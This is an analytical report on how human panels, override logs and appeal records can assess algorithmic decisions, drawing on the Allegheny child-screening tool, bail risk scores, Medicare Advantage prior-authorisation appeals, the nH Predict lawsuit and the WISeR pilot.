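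Kappa can also be low when people mostly agree. If two raters each call 90 per cent of decisions acceptable, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so 83 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.06. The figure of 0.04 therefore means that knowing one rater's verdict barely helps to predict which decisions another will reject, though the two may still agree about most decisions.

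A larger panel averages out some of these differences. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of *k* ratings as *k*κ / (1 + (*k* − 1)κ), where reliability means how closely a second panel of the same size would reproduce the first panel's scores. Using kappa (κ) as the reliability of one rater makes this a rough estimate.

| Question | Kappa | Estimated reliability of three raters | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
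|---|---|---|---|
| Did the decision contain an error? | 0.28 | 0.54 | 11 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 | 0.36 | 21 |
| Was it unacceptable? | 0.04 | 0.11 | 96 |

Laux's suggestion of using three people instead of two would help a little with the first question and hardly at all with the last. No agency will convene 96 people to judge one claim. A larger panel will also just make the same mistake more consistently if all its members share a misunderstanding, such as the belief that two paydays mean two jobs.

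Asking a narrower question is more promising. In the preprint's main study, groups of three rated 1,372 decisions. Their agreement, on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.23 on the level of harm. Raters could compare a diagnosis with a set of acceptable ones. To judge harm, they had to decide how long a delay is tolerable and where moderate harm becomes severe, and Chen and colleagues observe that clinicians set these thresholds differently. The raters already had defined scales, so written criteria need to go further and settle the points on which people differ. For a benefits panel, "count pay by the period in which the claimant earned it" would be more helpful than "assess whether the mismatch is serious".

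The same study offers a workable rule for escalation. The three raters scored harm from 0 to 3 and clinical validity from 0 to 2. One of three senior physicians decided if two harm scores were at least two points apart, if the validity scores included both 0 and 2, or if someone disputed a critical decision. This rule sent 23 per cent of decisions to a senior physician. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10 per cent of the rest, and in 2 per cent of those they changed the decision enough to cross the threshold for harm or acceptability. The random check catches some errors that the raters agreed on, which a panel that reviews only disagreements would miss. However, it judges those errors only by one senior physician's opinion, and physicians disagree on these questions.

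A panel should also record what was wrong with the AI's decision. When Chen and colleagues told AI systems only that a decision had been rejected, the systems fixed the error at the next step 24.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 24.0 per cent with no feedback. When the systems also received an explanation and a corrected action, they fixed 73.6 per cent of errors. But they made a new, potentially unsafe decision after 30.2 per cent of these detailed corrections, compared with 19.7 per cent of simple rejections, so someone still has to check what the system does next.

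### What carries over to benefits and child protection

Screening panels have an easier task because they can get more information by recalling a woman for tests, which can show that the panel was wrong. Dana's panel could likewise have asked about the two payments before it refused her claim. An agency could adopt this approach by telling panels to seek more evidence in doubtful cases before they make a harmful decision.

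Agencies could also keep most of the ScreenTrustCAD table, recording whether the tool, the caseworker or both raised a concern and how often the panel acted on each. They often have no equivalent of its last column, which showed who really had cancer. Without one, an agency whose panel rejects 95 per cent of the flags raised only by the tool can't tell whether the panel is sensibly ignoring a poor tool or dismissing a good one.

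How accurately an agency can count a panel's errors depends on the question the panel decided. Bank statements can show when an employer paid a claimant, so the agency could check a sample of finished claims and count the panel's errors on that question fairly accurately. Whether two people in one house live as a couple is partly a matter of judgement. If an appeal officer later reverses the panel, we know that they disagreed but not necessarily who was right.

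In child protection, as with bail, nobody can observe what the other decision would have led to. And if a panel leaves a child at home and no harm is reported, the child may still have been harmed. Even long follow-up, which supplied the missing outcomes for the London scans, can't supply them in child protection.

In such cases an agency can still test whether its panels are consistent by giving the same files to two panels that don't confer and calculating kappa. A low kappa would show that the outcome depends heavily on who sits on the panel, which is a good reason to rewrite the criteria. A high kappa would be harder to interpret, because two panels with the same training and the same prejudice about a family would also agree.

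## Records of staff overriding deployed systems

An agency that uses decision support can record what its staff do with the tool's output in real cases over years. Most experimenters lack this kind of evidence, but it seldom includes the right answer for each case.

### What an override log contains

A typical log lists the output the reviewer saw and the decision they made, sometimes with their reason and a supervisor's approval. An agency can use these entries to calculate an override rate, the share of outputs that staff didn't follow, but not to determine how many of the overrides were right.

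An override rate alone does not show how well a reviewer is checking a tool's decisions. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who reads every file and overrides exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5 per cent. So does a reviewer who barely looks and overrides 50 cases more or less at random, though he will probably fix two or three errors and create about 47 new ones. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the tool may nearly always be right or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

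Records of agreement are no easier to interpret than records of overrides. The judge in the Dane County trial usually agreed with the risk tool even when the researchers withheld its recommendation, so many of the agreements in a log may be decisions the reviewer would have made without the tool. An agency could measure the tool's influence if reviewers recorded a provisional decision before they saw the output. To measure the quality of the decisions, someone would have to work out the right answer for a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

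### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016, is one of the most studied deployed tools. When someone phones the child-protection hotline, a call worker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as physical abuse. For the rest, mostly reports of neglect, staff have discretion and the tool advises them.

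In the tool's first version, one model estimated the risk that a child would end up in care, and another estimated the risk that someone would report the child again. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's score for entering care reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in", which a supervisor could still override by documenting a reason.

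In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services describes three displays: a high-risk protocol, a low-risk protocol and a score without either protocol. Staff keep their discretion in all three.

Even for this one tool, published override rates differ. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports marked mandatory, which means that they overrode about a third. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the override rate at 21 per cent. The first paper counts reports up to the end of 2017, while the second counts each child in a family separately and includes data from 2018.

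A software fault let researchers study more than how often staff overrode the tool. It showed workers some wrong scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. Until the end of 2017, the tool's database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the true figure, for instance for a family's history with the agency. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but some were well off. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced.

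Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they weren't simply following it. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. The caseworkers who investigate don't see the score, so they can't have been copying it.

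The same researchers were more cautious two years later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a regression that controlled for the correct score, the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. Among otherwise similar reports, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score. This is odd because a worker who merely corrected for the fault would have treated these families no more strictly than others with the same correct score.

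The likely explanation is that the fault affected families with long records most, because a false zero makes no difference to a family whose true figure is zero. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a case's characteristics whether its score would be wrong, and the families with understated scores seem to have been at higher risk. Workers may therefore have responded to an alarming phone call without suspecting the score. The study is good evidence against blind obedience, but it doesn't show what share of wrong scores these workers would catch if the errors fell on ordinary families.

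Scores that were too high are more worrying. Workers investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all marked reports. But the later analysis suggests that they still investigated these reports more often than similar unmarked ones, and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. This looks like mild automation bias, though the later analysis included only 41 wrongly marked reports, so chance could also explain it.

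### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, using a hypothetical rule under which every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. In April 2022 the county told them that the identifiers in their data contained errors and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis with the new dataset in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

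| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' gap was less than half the tool's, but the comparison is less fair than it was in the original paper. The team had chosen the threshold of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. On the corrected figures, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of these children, compared with the workers' 47 per cent, and investigating more families makes a larger gap possible. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the overall rate constant, and they still find a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it. The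 main result therefore probably stands.

The two analyses gave different results on accuracy. In the first, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the second, the tool was correct for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. Their measure was also weak. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both outcomes.

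None of this establishes that the tool made the county fairer, since on these figures the gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reach a more favourable conclusion using records from 2010 to 2020. They find that the racial gap in investigations, which had been 11 points, narrowed by 3.3 points, and that the gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check whether something else had caused the change in removals, they also used a comparison group of reports that the county must investigate by law, which the tool could not affect.

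Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. That is fair as far as it goes, but the two studies answer different questions. Cheng's asks whether workers improve on the tool, and the newer one asks whether the tool improves on workers. Both answers can be yes. (Two of the three authors of the 2026 paper also co-wrote the 2017 report on the tool's development, so an independent replication would be welcome.)

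The longer study's findings still conflict with those of Fogliato and colleagues, who found no change in the gap. Their data cover only 19 months before the launch and 17 months after it, and the fault was present for all 17. The longer study includes years when the scores were correct and the county had revised the model.

It also finds that the narrowing came mostly from high-risk reports, where the display recommends an investigation by default. If so, the gap shrank where the county had put the most pressure on workers to follow the tool, so it is hard to claim that more discretion always means less disparity. In a field experiment at another agency, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together*) randomly gave child-protection workers access to a score and found smaller racial gaps among low-risk children. But only about 4 per cent of the children involved with that agency were Black, and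 its tool provided a score without a default recommendation.

### What the workers knew and what managers counted

Researchers can't tell from statistics why a worker overrode a score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors in the Allegheny office.

The workers often had information that the model didn't. In one case, they overrode a high score that seemed to be due mainly to the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but they investigated because the caller described a relative who was visiting the home and might be dangerous. They also discounted scores raised by repeated reports that seemed to come from parents fighting over custody.

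The tool predicts events over two years, while many workers thought their job was to decide whether the child was safe now. A supervisor who overrides a score of 19 because nobody is in immediate danger may still accept that the prediction is right. An analyst who counted her override as a forecast that no harm would follow would be judging her on a prediction she didn't make.

The county deliberately gave staff little information about the model, because its managers feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented, betting on scores before running the tool and sometimes leaving out a family member to see how the score changed. Many of their guesses were right, but some were wrong. For example, workers believed that a report with more people always got a higher score, although extra children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall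 from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

Managers also influenced the record of overrides. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory mark. Workers knew of no official limit, but they sensed that they had crossed one in some months. Some said they had therefore sometimes ordered an investigation against their own judgement. As one put it, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

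Each override of a mandatory mark also required a written explanation. The designers hoped this would make workers reflect and report bad scores. Workers found it tedious, and when they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score had been right, so several stopped bothering. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on changing it, but in a log this would look the same as growing trust.

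Kawakami and colleagues can't determine how many decisions the pressure changed, because their evidence is how thirteen people in one office said they felt about it. A manager might have described the same meetings as ordinary quality control.

Staff feedback changed the system at least once. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect what the caller had said. It is unclear whether overrides helped expose the database fault, because Fogliato and colleagues say only that the county discovered it some time after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had displayed the model's inputs, since a zero would stand out for a family with extensive records. Overrides could correct the decision about one family, but the fault kept producing wrong scores for others.

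### Judges and risk scores

Court records also show that a single statewide override rate can hide differences between counties and between defendants of different races. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 working paper by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. The gap grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and partly because judges overrode a low or moderate score more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score differently for Black children.

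Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool used in Virginia to recommend which offenders can safely avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges' likelihood of departing from its recommendations depended on a defendant's age, marital status, job and race. Age, marital status and job were associated with lighter sentences, while being Black was associated with longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over the years, whereas growing automation bias would be expected to increase it. Judges may have learned the tool's weaknesses, or they may only have returned to old habits.

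Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied whether judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations improve decisions. Courts assign bail cases to judges at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants and differences in results reflect the judges, not their caseloads. Of the 62 judges in the study, some did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

The researchers then added details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used. These details helped to predict the better judges' decisions, but not those of the worse judges. The better judges were more reluctant to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. With so few judges the pattern is only suggestive, but it implies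 that two judges could override the algorithm equally often, with one improving decisions and the other making them worse.

The nearest parallel to the Allegheny fault comes from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Bushway and others (2012), which found that judges became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Unlike the Allegheny workers, these judges were influenced more by underestimates than by overestimates.

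### Why field staff caught errors that laboratory participants miss

The Allegheny workers could apparently tell good advice from bad at least some of the time, while the recruiters in the JRC experiment could not. The best-supported explanation is that the Allegheny workers had extra information from the phone call and the county's own files, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in a typical laboratory study of risk scores read a short description containing the same facts that the algorithm used, such as age and criminal record. These participants have no other information that would help them catch an error.

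Extra information helps only people who pick out the relevant part. The weaker judges in the bail study had more information than the algorithm and used it to jail people from out of state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite work by Kleinberg and others, who found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

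Experience may partly explain why Allegheny workers overrode the tool, because many had learned to read the files before it existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found in the county's data that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without the tool. Following the scores more closely isn't necessarily worse, since most were reasonable. Senior staff also ordered far more investigations at the same level of risk, and some of those may have been unnecessary. Still, an agency with high turnover could gradually lose the people most able to notice a fault and mistake its falling override rate for progress.

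People may take more care on a real hotline than in an experiment that pays a small bonus, because the stakes are much higher, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Stakes are also high in bail court, where many judges did worse than the algorithm, so high stakes alone can't ensure that people make better decisions than an algorithm.

The selection of cases weakens the Allegheny result more than it explains it. An experiment can spread errors evenly over easy and hard cases, which a software fault doesn't do. If this fault mostly understated the risk of families who were obviously in trouble, the workers had an easier test than they would have had in a laboratory.

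Pressure from supervisors should have had the opposite effect, leading workers to catch fewer errors. The investigation rates are consistent with the interviews. After the tool's launch, the share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that should have carried the mandatory mark, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest. In Fogliato and colleagues' main model, the shift towards the tool came from reports in the mandatory range, and the score had no clear additional effect, although further checks suggested that high scores may also have mattered.

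The workers may have taken the mark as a serious warning, or they may have wanted to avoid the paperwork and the monthly meeting. The log would look the same in either case. An agency could distinguish these explanations by requiring a written reason for *accepting* the recommendation in a random share of marked cases, so that agreeing took as much effort as overriding. If overrides then became more common, workers had probably accepted some of the earlier recommendations to avoid the extra work.

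## Appeal records and what they can show

Appeal records show what happened when someone outside the agency objected, whereas an override log covers only the agency's own staff. US health insurance has unusually large published sets of appeal records. Most of them concern prior authorisation, where the insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. Prior authorisation is especially common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people on Medicare (federal insurance for those over 65 or with disabilities) can choose instead of the government-run version.

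### The Medicare Advantage figures

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (roughly 470,000), and the insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those at least in part (roughly 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

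These figures do not separate AI-supported decisions from others. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, collects totals for each contract with an insurer, but not the type of service or the role software played. A bill in Congress would require plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

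The same report has the first figures for 2025. Six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Insurers were required to publish percentages but not counts, so KFF weighted the percentages by enrolment. This gives a different average from counting requests, so the figures don't show that denials rose by half in a year. In 2024, for example, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 per cent. If the two had the same number of members, weighting by enrolment would give an average denial rate of 8.5 per cent, and counting requests about 6.4 per cent.

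Those two insurers also show why a low denial rate can mislead. Each denied about 13 requests per 100 members, but Elevance looks more generous because it received three times as many requests per member, which lowered its denial rate.

The reversal rate partly depends on what happens if the appeal fails. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace lack this automatic check, and reversed 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials respectively. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers re-examine their denials more carefully. A high reversal rate may therefore partly reflect a good appeals process.

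### What a reversal rate leaves open

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and the insurer reverses 80. Assume for now that every appeal is decided correctly, so the 80 reversed denials were wrong and the 20 upheld were right.

1. If all 900 unappealed denials were correct, 80 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 8 per cent.
2. If all 900 were wrong, 980 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 98 per cent.

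The record fits either of these and anything in between. In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong denials lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). The width of that range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of denials that people appeal. A higher reversal rate just moves the range up a little.

| Records | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Possible share of wrong denials |
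|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Appeals succeeded almost three times as often in Medicare Advantage as in traditional Medicare, but we can't tell which programme wrongly denied a larger share because the ranges for that share overlap so much.

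People are more likely to appeal when they or their doctors think the case is strong, so it is hard to believe that unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones. Assuming that they are would give a single error rate of 80 per cent for all denials.

A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean that the original denial was an error. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents. If 50 of the 80 reversals in the example depended on a document that the insurer didn't have when it first decided, only 30 of those denials were wrong on the information available, and the range becomes 3 to 93 per cent.

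Whether those 50 should count as errors depends on what the organisation is assessing. Dana's bank statements were new to the agency, so it might fairly leave her case out when assessing the caseworker, but it should include it when assessing the whole process, because nobody had asked for the statements.

A reversed denial can also be wrongly attributed to new evidence. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a cancer patient whose insurer refused a CT scan. Her doctor appealed with more information, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the first request. The inspectors' physicians found that the original request had already contained enough information to justify approval. Appeal reviewers can also uphold wrong denials, so the appeal record alone can't strictly rule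 out any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Reviewing denials that nobody appealed

To narrow the range, qualified reviewers can take a random sample of the 900 unappealed denials and decide each case afresh. If they review 100 and find 10 wrong, the best estimate is that 90 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 170, or 17 per cent of all denials. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure plausibly lies between 12 and 24 per cent. A sample of 400 with the same share of errors would narrow that to about 15 to 20 per cent. These estimates assume that the reviewers judge correctly, and the low agreement among clinical experts gives reason to doubt that.

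The Inspector General's office similarly drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, whether or not they had been appealed, from those that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After the office dropped ineligible cases, specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and physicians examined those that depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and so would probably have been approved in the traditional programme.

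Only 3 per cent of all denials were wrong denials that insurers had reversed within three months, mostly after an appeal. About three-quarters of the wrong denials therefore still stood, though this fraction is approximate because the 3 per cent probably rests on a handful of cases. Yet insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed.

An earlier study by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016. Judging by the 2019 sample, that figure is almost six times the share of denials that were wrong, while counting only the reversals would give a share about four times too low.

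The 13 per cent figure depends on the standard used to judge the denials. Many of these denials followed the insurers' own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, but CMS's guidance was too vague for the inspectors to say whether CMS would have forbidden the insurer's rule.

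The files also showed causes that affected more than one person. One insurer's software failed to send certain payment claims to a member of staff. It picked the wrong tax number, treated an in-network clinic as out-of-network and refused to pay. The insurer noticed only when the inspectors asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. In another case, after a clinic disputed a refusal, the insurer found that its system had misread the dates covered by an earlier approval. It then paid the claim and updated the system.

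### Who appeals and who doesn't

After a denial, a patient can go without the treatment, pay for it or appeal. A patient who can afford a $112 walker may buy it instead of appealing, and the insurer's record will then contain an unappealed denial.

Patients have to know that they can appeal. Many people, including some on Medicare, find their coverage confusing and don't know how to file an appeal, according to a KFF survey cited in *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a blog post by the billing company Sunknowledge.

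An appeal also takes a doctor's time. Each physician completes an average of 40 prior authorisation requests a week, according to an American Medical Association survey reported in The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. If each request took 15 minutes, the requests alone would take ten hours a week, before any appeals. A practice with spare staff can probably challenge more denials than one without, so a patient's chances of overturning a denial may depend partly on which practice treats her.

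Delay can make a successful appeal pointless. One patient in the Inspector General's sample still had pain and weakness in a hand five months after a fall, and the insurer refused an MRI until the patient had an X-ray. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal, but the inspectors' physicians warned that muscles and ligaments might retract during the delay. The published totals do not distinguish reversals that come too late to help from those that come in time.

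Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers, from 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. Its rate may be low because these doctors settle most disagreements before a formal denial, or because they are reluctant to appeal against their own organisation, but KFF's figures don't show which.

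AI may make appeals easier to write. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it to patients as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI to deny care. A tool that drafts a letter from the denial notice and the medical records removes some of the work, but the patient still needs the records and has to wait. If such tools spread, reversal rates will become harder to compare over time. Easier appeals would probably bring in weaker cases, so the rate could fall even if insurers denied the same requests as before. The range of possible error rates would narrow, though, because more denials would have been reviewed a second time.

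### The nH Predict lawsuit

ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a suit that relatives of two deceased Medicare Advantage members filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors' judgement and ended nursing-home coverage too early. It also alleges that over 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

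Even if the 90 per cent figure is accurate, we can infer little from it about patients who didn't appeal, for the reasons above. It also doesn't show by itself that the tool was at fault, because Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed denials in 2024 across all services, including denials made without AI. To attribute the high rate to the tool, we would want the reversal rate for similar nursing-home denials made without it.

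UnitedHealth replies that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise", because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims continue, since UnitedHealth's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The case therefore depends largely on who made the decisions, which a reversal rate can't show.

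Internal documents might, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over many of them. They include:

- policies and staff training on nursing-home claims since January 2017, more than two years before the company says it began using the tool
- records of what the tool was for and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
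- performance reviews and disciplinary records of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care
- projected savings on care after hospital
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and its members' names

The company may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines that the tool is based on. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise suggests the tool may have increased denials, but the company started using both in the same period, so the rise can't separate the tool's effect from naviHealth's.

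No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement, and the suit is still a proposed class action. On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

### How a tool that only routes cases can shape denials

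Even if UnitedHealth is right that nH Predict never denied a claim, the tool could still have changed who got care. Managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT that InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises. The company describes the tool as a guide. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours of leeway on a projection of 20 days. If it applied to an average, a coordinator who gave one patient an extra week would have to shorten other patients' stays. In both cases a person makes the decision, but the projection limits what she can decide without trouble from her manager. The monthly meetings in Allegheny County limited staff in the same way.

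A tool can also influence which requests are denied by selecting the ones a person examines. For example, an insurer's software might approve routine requests immediately and send the rest to clinicians, the only people who can deny them.

1. Two groups of patients have equally good requests, but the software sends 20 per cent of the first group's to a clinician and 40 per cent of the second group's.
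2. The clinicians deny a quarter of what they see from each group.
3. The first group therefore has 5 per cent of its requests denied and the second group 10 per cent.

The two groups were treated unequally, even though the software denied nothing and the clinicians treated everyone who reached them alike. If the clinicians are always right, every denial was deserved, but the software approved requests from the first group that a clinician would have refused. If the clinicians sometimes make mistakes, the second group suffers more of them. Individual appeals would reveal neither problem, because appeal officers never see the automatic approvals.

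### WISeR and payment for denials

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for very few services. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot extended the requirement to more services, including steroid injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI.

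A contractor's pay rises with the spending it prevents. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office found CMS calculates this pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, an article by health economists in The Independent, points out that a company earns more when it denies more. The article says the pilot could save money but calls for close monitoring.

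CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits decisions and cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense. The contractor gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal overturns the denial.

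That last safeguard depends on how willing people are to challenge denials. If a contractor earned $100 for each denial that stood and doctors got one in ten wrong denials reversed, it would still earn an average of $90 per wrong denial, before costs and penalties. Formal appeals may be rare because, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, and so must treat the patient without knowing whether anyone will pay. Resubmission is easier, so the deterrent probably depends more on resubmissions and CMS's audits than on formal appeals.

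Early figures from Texas suggest that many requests refused at first are approved once a physician reviews them. About 62 per cent of requests won approval initially, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after physician review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the *Washington Post*. Of every 38 requests that failed at first, 22 later succeeded. These approvals may not be counted as appeals, so WISeR's records could show few appeals even while more than half of initial refusals were being reversed. One contractor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if so, its software would still determine which patients wait for a physician.

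The first results cover January to June 2026. Compared with other states, the six pilot states had 15.0 per cent fewer visits for epidural steroid injections and 19.5 per cent fewer for the other listed services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services that needed no authorisation showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The researchers can't yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeal records won't answer that either, because when a doctor stops offering an injection to avoid the paperwork, there is no denial to appeal.

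CMS found problems early. Hanson reports that between January and March it wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reads the group's first batch of documents as evidence of widespread delays and denials and of reported harm to patients. The group is a critic of the programme, and reports of harm don't show how common it is. In a June letter published by Rep. Suzan DelBene's office (2026), lawmakers asked for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates.

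### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some states have responded to AI in insurance by requiring clinicians to make or review denials. Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review any denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make such denials. Both laws go further than the general rights to human review, because a clinician must consider the case before the patient is told of a denial.

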